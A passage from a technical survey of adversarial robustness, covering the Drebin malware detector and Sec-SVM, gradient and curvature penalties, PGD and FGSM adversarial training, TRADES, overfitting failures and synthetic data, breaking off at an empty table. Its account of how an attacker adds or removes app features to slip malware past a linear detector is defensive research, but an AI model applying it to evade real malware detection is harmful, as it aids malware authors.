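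If the changes occur naturally, Xu and colleagues suggest estimating them from the data. The builder splits the training examples into two halves, treats one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and chooses the norm and c to fit the differences. If an attacker makes the changes, the norm and c have to come from the threat model.

### Even weights against Android malware

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) tested the ℓ∞ idea on Drebin, an Android malware detector. Drebin checks an app for a long list of features without running it. Some features come from the app's manifest, a file that declares such things as the permissions it needs. Others come from the code, such as web addresses or calls to sensitive system functions. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a linear support vector machine adds up the weights of those present.

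The attacker can add any feature, because requesting an extra permission doesn't disturb the app and a web address can go in a function that the app never calls. Removing features is harder. The attacker can't drop a permission that the malware needs, and hiding a system call requires encrypting part of the code, which may break the app or add new suspicious features. The perturbation set therefore allows additions everywhere but removals only from the code. Each added or removed feature counts as 1, so the budget is an ℓ1 limit and the dual norm is the largest absolute weight.

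Demontis and colleagues set lower and upper limits on every weight, which has much the same effect as an ℓ∞ penalty but allows different limits for features that are easier or harder to change. They chose the limits by simulating attacks on held-out training data and scoring detection both with and without the attacks. They compared this detector, Sec-SVM, with the ordinary one and with an earlier defense that averages 50 linear classifiers trained on random subsets of the data and features.

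The data contained 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones, labelled by antivirus scanners. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the detectors on 30,000 apps, gave the simulated attackers another 30,000, and tested on the rest. They kept the 10,000 most informative features out of more than a million. All detection rates below are for a threshold that flags 1% of harmless apps.

They tried five levels of attack:

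- no change to the malware
- a commercial tool that disguises code, used without any knowledge of the detector
- mimicry, which makes the features resemble those of harmless apps
- an attack computed on a copy of the detector, trained on the attacker's own data
- an attack with full knowledge of the detector's weights

The strongest attack is easy to compute. The attacker sorts the features by absolute weight and goes down the list, changing each feature they can change if doing so would lower the score.

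Without an attack, the averaged classifiers detected more than 96% of the malware, and the ordinary detector and Sec-SVM did only slightly worse. Against an attacker with full knowledge, the ordinary detector's rate fell to 60% after two feature changes. Sec-SVM's rate fell that far only after 15 changes, 7.5 times as many (the paper rounds this up to about ten times). The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector, 1 in the averaged one and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. Two changes can therefore lower the ordinary detector's score by up to 5, while an equal drop in Sec-SVM's score takes at least ten changes.

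Spreading the weights evenly also changed how the attack modified apps. Against the ordinary detector, the attack most often added a call that reads text messages. Against Sec-SVM, it mostly removed features, because the tuning had allowed larger weights for features typical of malware than for those typical of harmless apps. Removing features is harder and riskier for a malware writer than adding them, so counting changes probably understates the benefit of even weights.

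The disguising tool had little effect on the detectors that used all the features, since it wasn't designed to fool them and left most of the features intact. Mimicry was less effective than the attacks that used weights, but after many changes it made the features of malicious and harmless apps nearly identical. The choice of weights then no longer matters, and the builder needs features that are harder to change. A version of Sec-SVM that tried this by using only the manifest detected clearly less malware, even without an attack.

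### From weights to input gradients

A neural network has no single weight vector, but close to an input x its loss behaves roughly like a linear function. The slope of that function is the input gradient of the loss, ∇L(x). A first-order expansion gives

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The derivation for linear scores now applies to the second term. The largest value of ∇L(x)·δ within a budget of ε is ε times the gradient's dual norm, so an approximate version of the min-max objective is

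min over θ of E[ L(x) + ε·‖∇L(x)‖* ]

For ℓ∞ changes, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Training doesn't require running an attack, but it does require second derivatives, because the optimizer must compute how each parameter affects the gradient.

This penalty is older than the study of adversarial examples. In 1992 Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun proposed "double backpropagation", which trains a network to reduce both its loss and the rate at which the loss changes with the input. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested it as a defence by adding λ times the squared ℓ2 length of the input gradient to the cross-entropy loss. They trained small networks on MNIST, SVHN and a collection of printed letters, and chose λ so that accuracy on unaltered images barely fell.

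The networks trained with the penalty resisted altered images computed on other networks, and at large budgets they usually did so better than networks trained on one-step attacks. They seemed vulnerable to attacks computed on themselves, but those altered images also fooled every other network, and many looked more like the wrong digit than the original one. Part of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from real changes in the images' content. On SVHN, combining the penalty with training on attacks protected best against direct attacks.

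But most of these tests used a single gradient step. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) objected that nobody had tested gradient penalties thoroughly or shown that they give much robustness on complex images.

### Why a small gradient at the data point is not enough

The first-order expansion underestimates the loss even in the linear example with weights (3, −1, 0.5). Under cross-entropy, the size of the input gradient is the size of the weights times the probability of the wrong label. At a score of 3 that probability is 4.7%, so the absolute values of the gradient's entries add up to only 0.21. For an ℓ∞ change of 0.67, the first-order estimate of the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.19, but the true loss rises to 0.69, where the prediction flips.

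Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 30 and shrinks the gradient to about 4 × 10⁻¹², but the prediction still flips at 0.67. A model can thus lower a penalty on the loss gradient by becoming more confident, without becoming more stable. The tiny gradient may also stop a gradient-based attack from finding the flip, which is one form of gradient masking. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this in a rival defence called distillation. Its gradients vanished so completely that the attack often left the image unchanged, but images altered to attack other networks fooled it easily.

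Penalizing the network's Jacobian instead, the matrix of derivatives of each score with respect to each input, would avoid the confidence problem, but the Jacobian can also change between x and x + δ. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computed upper bounds on how strongly a network can magnify changes anywhere within a ball. These bounds were close to the size of the Jacobian at the centre only when the ball was very small. A budget such as 8/255 for each of 3,072 inputs may allow changes far larger than that.

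In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the gradient quickly becomes inaccurate as the input changes. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues altered test images by up to 4/255 in one step along the gradient's sign, the network still classified 38.0% of them correctly. When they took 20 smaller steps within the same limit, recomputing the gradient at each one, it classified 0.2% correctly. After some extra training on altered images, the network classified 61.0% correctly with one step and 56.9% with 20. One gradient was now almost as informative as 20 because the loss around each image was much closer to linear.

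### Curvature regularization

The natural correction is to add the next term of the expansion, which describes how the gradient itself changes:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs. Its largest eigenvalue ν measures how sharply the loss can bend upwards in any direction. Let g be the ℓ2 length of the gradient and let a be the rise in loss needed to flip the label. If the expansion is accurate, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved that any ℓ2 change that flips the label has a length of at least

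(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νa/g²) − 1)

The bound is exact when the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. For a = 1, it gives the values below, where the last column is the limit as the gradient shrinks to zero.

| Largest curvature ν | Smallest flip, g = 1 | Smallest flip, g near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Removing the gradient nearly doubles the change that the attacker needs when the curvature is low, but hardly increases it when the curvature is high.

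The loss around a CIFAR-10 image can curve in 3,072 directions, too many to penalize one by one, but the curvature is large in only a few. The direction of greatest curvature lies fairly close to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after training on altered images, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The curvature regularizer, CURE, therefore penalizes curvature in a single direction. It takes a short step along the gradient's sign, recomputes the gradient there, and penalizes the squared difference between the two gradients.

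The penalty needs two backward passes through the network, whereas a strong attack during training needs about ten. Twenty epochs with the penalty were enough to make an already trained network much more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a wide network's accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 83.1%. A 100-step attack lowered the 41.4% only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker, so gradient masking was probably not the main reason for the gain.

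This is compatible with the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, since a linear function is only dangerous if its slope is steep. Low curvature ensures that the slope at the image also describes the function around it, and training can then reduce the slope there.

### Penalizing the error of the linear approximation

CURE still measures curvature in one direction and close to the image. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead looked for the place in the perturbation set where the first-order expansion is most wrong. They defined the linearity error as

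γ(x) = max over δ in S of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ |

By this definition, no allowed change δ can raise the loss by more than |∇L(x)·δ| + γ(x). In the linear example above, the true worst loss of 0.69 is the sum of the original loss (0.05), the gradient term (0.14) and the linearity error (0.50), which the gradient penalty alone leaves out.

The training method, LLR, adds a weighted penalty for each of the two terms. The bound covers all of S, but computing γ(x) requires a maximization over S, so LLR needs the kind of search that the gradient penalty had avoided. LLR approximates it with a few gradient steps, and a poor search can underestimate the error just as a weak attack underestimates the worst loss. However, a few steps are usually enough. In the researchers' tests, adversarial training with one or two attack steps produced networks with linearity errors of around 10, while four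 or more steps reduced the errors to around 0.1. Penalizing the error directly prevents the network from developing a curved loss surface on which a short search fails.

On ImageNet, LLR trained a robust network five times as fast as adversarial training and reached 47% accuracy under attack at 4/255. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Qin and colleagues trained the same wide network by several methods and tested each version against increasingly strong attacks. Under the strongest attack, LLR kept 52.8% accuracy, adversarial training 49.8% and CURE 45.5%. Judged by the weakest attack alone, adversarial training would have looked slightly better than LLR, at 57.9% to 56.4%.

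The public ranking RobustBench tests such models with a standard set of strong attacks. It also lists the method Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks. The scores below are for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Jacobian-based training | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Curvature regularization | 83.11% | 38.50% |
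| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Local linearity regularization | 86.28% | 52.84% |

The Jacobian-based network is practically as vulnerable as an undefended one. The two methods that control how the gradient changes near the image do far better, but both are still far behind Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. The networks differ in size and design, so small gaps between their scores mean little, and the scores alone can't show why a method failed.

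*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a penalty for nonlinearity to low-compute adversarial training to prevent robustness from suddenly collapsing. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes a proven upper bound on the curvature of the whole network. That bound holds at every input and doesn't depend on a search, but it may be much higher than the real curvature near the data.

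### Penalizing a fixed set of directions

All these penalties for networks differentiate the loss or the scores with respect to the input. In August 2026, Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, showed that a useful penalty doesn't require this. Their method applies to networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, components that replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Each ReLU layer therefore makes a correction to its input, namely the output minus the input. The method works as follows:

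1. Run the image through the network and record the correction at each ReLU layer.
2. Send each correction through the remaining linear layers, leaving out the later ReLUs. The result is a direction in which the network's scores tend to shift.
3. Add a random multiple of each direction, between −1 and 1, to the scores, and penalize any departure from the network's original prediction.

The network's layers fix the number of directions, and each image determines the directions themselves, so no search is needed. The MNIST network in the experiments has seven. Each corresponds to a direction in the 784-pixel input space, and the researchers used these input directions to check that the seven matter. A strong set of attacks caused errors on 28.0% of the test digits. Removing the part of each attack that lay along the seven input directions reduced this to 9.2%, while removing the part along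 seven random directions reduced it only to 25.4%.

Johnson and Rim measured each budget as a fraction of the image's ℓ2 length. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9.2, so a relative budget of 0.02 allows a change of about 0.18. They compared their penalty with adversarial training that used 3 or 40 attack steps per update. All the defended networks had accuracy above 99.4% on unperturbed images.

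| Budget | No defence | Seven directions | 3-step training | 40-step training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relative ℓ2 0.012 | 99.10% | 99.20% | 99.17% | 99.16% |
| relative ℓ2 0.020 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| relative ℓ2 0.075 | 88.40% | 94.94% | 96.15% | 96.64% |
| relative ℓ2 0.150 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |
| ℓ∞ 0.05 | 90.32% | 95.46% | 97.34% | 97.44% |
| ℓ∞ 0.15 | 0.00% | 12.57% | 38.42% | 47.76% |

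The penalty matched 40-step training up to a relative ℓ2 budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.020. It did worse beyond those budgets, and under ℓ∞ it did worse at every budget tested. This is expected from the construction, because larger changes switch more ReLUs on or off, and the recorded corrections no longer describe the network.

Matching multi-step training at a budget of 0.012 is a modest achievement, since the undefended network classified only ten fewer of the 10,000 test images correctly. The results at 0.075, the budget used for training, are more informative. At that budget, the penalty prevented more than half of the errors that attacks caused in the undefended network, but 3-step training prevented more.

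The time saved also depends on which training method the penalty is compared with. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 12.7 seconds with the penalty and 110.5 seconds with 40-step training. For 3-step training, the researchers' timing formula gives 13.4 seconds. So a short search for the worst change gave a more robust network than the penalty's fixed directions did, in nearly the same time.

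## Adversarial training: learning from the worst nearby inputs

Before each weight update, adversarial training attacks the current model by searching for a small change to each training input that worsens the model's prediction. It then trains the model on the altered inputs.

### One update, step by step

For images with an ℓ∞ budget ε, one update on a batch of training images works as follows:

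1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the altered image, and move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the perturbation set: move any value that has changed by more than ε back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 back into the pixel range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
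5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters at the altered images, and take an ordinary training step against it.

The next batch needs a fresh attack because the parameters have changed. Steps 1 to 4 are called projected gradient descent (PGD), since raising the loss is the same as descending on minus the loss. Leaving aside the pixel range, each repetition computes

δ ← clip( δ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε )

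The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used on GoogLeNet, takes a single step of full size from the original image:

δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For an ℓ2 budget, step 3 instead shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

This example uses an invented model with two input features, a score w·x with w = (2, −1), and the loss log(1 + e^(−score)) for an input whose true label is +1. The input is x = (0.5, 0.4), the budget is 0.1 and the step size is 0.08.

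| Stage | Change δ | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| original input | (0, 0) | 0.60 | 0.437 |
| random start | (0.05, −0.02) | 0.72 | 0.397 |
| after one step | (−0.03, 0.06) | 0.48 | 0.482 |
| after two steps and projection | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.30 | 0.554 |

The second step would have led to (−0.11, 0.14), so the projection cuts both entries back to the limit. At the altered input (0.4, 0.5), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.17, −0.21). A training step with learning rate 1 changes the weights to (2.17, −0.79), which lowers the worst loss from 0.554 to 0.484. FGSM would have found the same δ in one step because the score is linear. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the input changes, so recomputing it at each step helps.

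The extra steps require much more computation. With seven attack steps, each update needs eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for ordinary training and two for FGSM training.

### Why the gradient at the worst input is useful

Let φ(θ) be the worst loss at one training input, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. The trainer wants to lower φ, but step 5 treats δ as fixed, although the worst change depends on θ. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s justifies this shortcut. Suppose S is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and exactly one change δ* is worst. Then

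∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

The reason is easiest to see when S contains only a few changes. If one of them gives a clearly higher loss than the others, a small enough parameter update can't alter which one is worst. Near θ, φ therefore equals the loss at δ*, so the two have the same gradient.

If several input changes tie for worst, the rate at which φ changes in any direction is the largest of the rates for their losses, counting decreases as negative. Suppose two input changes tie, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step in direction (−1, −2), against the first gradient, lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 3, so the worst loss goes up. A step in direction (−1, 0) would lower both losses.

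Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst input lowers the worst loss, provided the gradient isn't zero. They proved that a step along the gradient raises the worst loss and inferred that the opposite step lowers it. They overlooked that when several inputs tie for worst, both steps can raise it. Cevher (2023) gives a counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, using the maximum of θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but lowering θ to −0.1 raises the worst loss from 0 to 0.1.

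Two other assumptions fail for neural networks. First, networks with ReLUs have kinks where the loss has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training practically never lands exactly on one. Second, and more seriously, PGD finds a local maximum that may not be the worst change in S. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a suboptimal change can give a useless update direction, even one of length zero, which stops training. Mądry and colleagues had argued in their original paper that a local maximum is still the worst change within some smaller part of S, so the update at least makes progress against that adversarial example.

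The gaps in the theory seem to do little harm in practice. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues built a method, described in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), that collects several harmful input changes and looks for a model update that lowers the loss on all of them. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages. But PGD training still gave better results on networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, a common component that rescales internal values, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

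Small updates may be part of the reason. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that if the attacker and trainer take turns best-responding to each other, training may never settle, even for a linear classifier. The spam filter and its simulated spammers cycled in a similar way. Ordinary adversarial training changes the weights only slightly before attacking again, so the proof doesn't directly apply to it.

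### The first networks to withstand strong attacks

Mądry and colleagues first checked whether PGD finds bad enough changes. For individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many different local maxima of the loss, about as far apart as random points in the set of allowed changes, but with nearly the same value. This suggests that other gradient-based attacks won't easily find a much worse change, although a rare one could exist. It also means that one random start per update is enough, especially since each image gets a new one in every epoch.

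They then trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with a budget of 8/255. The PGD attack in training took seven steps of 2/255, for a total of 14/255, which is enough to cross most of the set from any starting point.

| Training inputs | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| altered by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
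| altered by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified images altered by FGSM better than unaltered ones, but it misclassified every image altered by PGD. FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network could learn to recognize them, and the changes revealed the label.

On MNIST, the robust network was trained against attacks of 40 steps, with a step size of 0.01 and a perturbation budget of 0.3. It kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, and these acted as brightness thresholds. When the researchers built such thresholds into a network by hand instead of training it on attacks, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

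### Choosing the attack steps

Training with more attack steps usually makes a model more robust but lowers its clean accuracy. Cevher's lecture compares one training method with 5, 10 and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy at the end of training was 86.7%, 85.3% and 81.7%, while accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, was 41.0%, 44.1% and 45.3%. Going from 10 to 20 steps raised accuracy under APGD by about one point and lowered clean accuracy by more than three.

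That method, BETA, also changes what the attack maximizes. The usual attack maximizes the cross-entropy loss, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a wrong label. Suppose an attack could alter a picture of a dog in two ways. The first gives "dog" a probability of 0.49 and "cat" 0.51, so the classifier mislabels the picture with a loss of 0.71. The second gives "dog" 0.26 and three other labels 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. The classifier still labels the picture correctly, but the loss is 1.35, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy would choose this harmless change.

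*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) gives the attacker and the trainer different goals. For each wrong label, the BETA attack searches for the change that raises that label's score furthest above the true label's score, then keeps the most successful of these changes. The trainer lowers the cross-entropy loss on the changed input as usual. With ten classes, this takes nine searches per image instead of one.

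### TRADES and the weight on stability

TRADES, a widely used alternative from 2019, changes the trainer's loss. An input counts against robust accuracy either because the model already misclassifies it or because some allowed change flips a correct prediction. TRADES has a term for each case:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels for input x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities for the unaltered and altered inputs are identical and grows as they differ more. An attack like PGD searches for the input change that makes this divergence largest. The weight β sets how much stability counts compared with accuracy.

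Consider an invented case with two labels and two sets of parameters:

| Parameters | Probability of true label, unaltered | Same, under the worst change | First term | KL | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.357 | 0.006 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

With β = 1, A has the lower training loss because it is more confident on the unaltered input. Raising β to 6 gives the lower loss to B, whose prediction barely changes when the input is altered.

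The second term doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images. But when the model misclassifies an unaltered input, this term pushes the model to make the same mistake on nearby inputs, and only the first term corrects it.

The best β depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, tried values from 2 to 6 on CIFAR-10 with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. As β rose, clean accuracy fell steadily from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% at β = 3 and fell to 70.7% at β = 6. Earlier work on convolutional networks had found β = 5 to be best, so copying β from another network can lower both clean and robust accuracy.

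### Catastrophic overfitting: one-step training collapses

FGSM training takes several times less compute than PGD training, but it is unreliable. Adding a random start often makes it work. On RobustBench, a small network trained this way has 43.2% robust accuracy, close to the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' larger one. But one-step training can suddenly fail, often within a single epoch. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under multi-step attacks drops to nearly zero, while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply and may exceed clean accuracy. The FGSM-trained network in the table above shows the same pattern.

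Clean accuracy doesn't reliably reveal the collapse. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had a clean accuracy of 90.3%, higher than that of the PGD-trained one. To detect the collapse, the builder has to run a multi-step attack on a sample of images during training, because the failed network would score very well on a one-step test.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM changes of different sizes. It did well against changes of 6/255 but badly against changes of 2/255. Every training attack had used the same step size, so the network had learned to keep the loss low at that distance but let it rise between there and the original image. Some altered images had a lower loss than the originals. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that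 such images are closely tied to the start of the collapse, and that suppressing them can prevent it.

Teymourian and colleagues also found an early warning that costs almost nothing. One-step training already computes an input gradient to make the attack, and the weight update can supply another at the altered image. If the loss is nearly linear between the two points, the gradients point in almost the same direction and the cosine of the angle between them is close to 1. In one run this cosine began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. (The curvature penalty CURE compares gradients at two points in a similar way.)

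Their training method uses these gradients to set the step size. Let v be the slope of the loss at the altered image, measured along the attack's direction, divided by the slope where the step began. If the loss is linear, v is 1 and a longer step does more damage. If the slope has fallen by half, v is 0.5, and a quadratic curve would peak after twice the step. SORA sets

α* = 0.02 / (1 − v)

with a maximum of 16/255 for a budget of 8/255. For v = 0.5 the step is 0.04, or about 10/255, and once v exceeds about 0.68 the maximum applies. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between 0 and α*. SORA averages v over earlier batches, so it needs no extra pass through the network. It also leaves out the projection onto the budget, so some training changes are larger than 8/255.

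The table compares one-step methods on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, and on 100 classes of ImageNet. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, the set of strong attacks that RobustBench uses, with perturbations of up to 8/255. N-FGSM adds more random noise than usual, and AAER suppresses the abnormal images that Lin identified.

| Training method | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, robust |
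|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.5% | 0.4% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

The most important result is the large gap on PathMNIST, where N-FGSM and AAER lost nearly all their robustness despite having avoided collapse on the standard benchmarks. Teymourian and colleagues used the best published settings for each competing method. They also searched for new settings, but found none that worked on PathMNIST without performing significantly worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size for almost all of training, so adapting the step size made little difference.

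The SORA paper's explanation of why the method works is less certain than the result. The paper stresses the value of varied step sizes, but on PathMNIST, removing the random variation between pixels only lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the adaptive step size lowered it to 17.2%.

Another remedy changes the budget for individual images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted each batch by the model's confidence in the true label. Training stayed stable when they doubled the budget for the highest-confidence group, but doubling it for the lowest-confidence group made a collapse more likely. The model already misclassified most of the images in the lowest-confidence group, and strong attacks on them taught it to rely on the pattern of the attack instead of the content of the picture.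 Halving the budget for the lowest-confidence 32nd of each batch raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.5 points.

The DDG method gives the few highest-confidence images in a batch a perturbation budget of 12/255, the few lowest-confidence images 4/255 and the rest 8/255. It also adjusts the labels of misclassified images and penalizes sudden shifts in the output. On CIFAR-10 it reached 60.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and still had 59.7% at the end of training. The best ten-step training method in the comparison had 56.4% and needed about ten times as much computation. However, PGD scores can overstate a model's robustness. That ten-step method had 55.2% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 49.5% under AutoAttack.

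Other methods make a single step more effective by starting from a better point. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that start from the change found for the same image in the previous epoch, so the single steps add up to a longer search across epochs.

### Robust overfitting: training too long

Multi-step training fails more slowly, through robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on test images. Cevher's lecture gives CIFAR-10 results at the best point and at the end of training.

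| Training method | Clean accuracy, best → end | Under 10-step PGD, best → end |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.0% → 75.4% | 42.6% → 1.5% |
| 10-step PGD | 83.7% → 83.2% | 46.7% → 39.9% |
| 10-step TRADES | 81.6% → 81.4% | 47.9% → 42.3% |
| 10-step BETA | 85.4% → 85.3% | 45.7% → 45.4% |

The first row shows catastrophic overfitting and the next two show robust overfitting. PGD training lost seven points of robustness, while BETA lost almost none. Clean accuracy hardly moved during PGD training, so monitoring it alone would miss the drop in robustness. At the end of training, BETA's advantage over PGD training was 5.5 points under ten-step PGD but only 1.5 under APGD. The PGD-trained network also did better under APGD than under plain PGD, although APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, so small differences between these numbers mean little.

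Lin argues that both failures, as well as ordinary overfitting, happen because networks memorize particular training patterns too strongly. Schmidt and colleagues showed that robust training needs much more data, which makes it especially prone to this problem.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, who described robust overfitting in 2020, found that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all the newer training methods of the time. On RobustBench, their network has 53.4% robust accuracy and the smaller TRADES network has 53.1%. Wu and colleagues describe a typical procedure, which holds out 1,024 training images, attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch, and keeps the version of the network that performs best on them. With so few images, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so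 the chosen epoch may not be exactly the best one.

Weight averaging smooths out the last part of training. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each update, moves it slightly towards the current weights, for example by setting it to 99.5% of the old copy plus 0.5% of the current weights. This copy, which mostly reflects the last few hundred updates, becomes the finished model. For one network that RobustBench lists with and without averaging, averaging raised robust accuracy from 61.6% to 62.5% and clean accuracy from 90.6% to 91.2%.

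Both remedies limit the damage from having too few images. The bigger gains have come from adding more.

### Synthetic images

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. After training on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it can produce millions of new ones. RobustBench lists results for the same large architecture, WideResNet-70-16, trained with different amounts of synthetic data. The training methods also differ somewhat, so the synthetic images don't account for all of the improvement.

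| Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 1 million | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

The last row comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used half as many images as the row above but a generator that made more realistic ones, and gained more than four points. A smaller network likewise reached 67.3% with 20 million of the newer images, compared with 63.4% with 100 million of the older ones. Image quality therefore matters at least as much as quantity. Training on the synthetic images also beat earlier results that used additional real photographs.

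Real images become almost unnecessary once there are enough good synthetic ones. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images and tested it with 40-step PGD. Trained only on real CIFAR-10 images, the model reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy. With 20% synthetic images, these rose to 91.3% and 66.7%. Robust accuracy peaked at 73.8% with 90% synthetic images and was still 73.6% with no real images.

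Diffusion models can also provide training targets. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains classifiers both to predict labels and to match a diffusion model's internal features. These features were already partly robust, and matching them improved adversarial training consistently on several datasets.

### How far scale can go

Larger networks also help. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, making the CIFAR-10 network ten times wider raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8% and its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%. Very small MNIST networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training.

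Bartoldson and colleagues turned such observations into scaling laws, formulas that predict robust accuracy from the size of the network, the number of training images and the quality of the synthetic ones. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had divided their computation poorly among these three factors. Dividing it better allowed a network half as wide as Wang and colleagues' to reach 71.6% robust accuracy, slightly higher than theirs. The largest network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, reached 73.7%.

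The same formulas predict that robust accuracy at 8/255 will gradually level off at about 90%. The human comparison described earlier also gave about 90%. This agreement makes the ceiling plausible, but both figures are rough. The formulas extrapolate well beyond any network trained so far, and a new kind of network or training method could follow a different curve.

Wu and colleagues' vision transformers partly test this. Researchers had considered transformers unsuitable for robust training on small datasets because they overfit easily, but training on 50 million synthetic images largely prevented the overfitting. All the networks below used a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

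| Vision transformer | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
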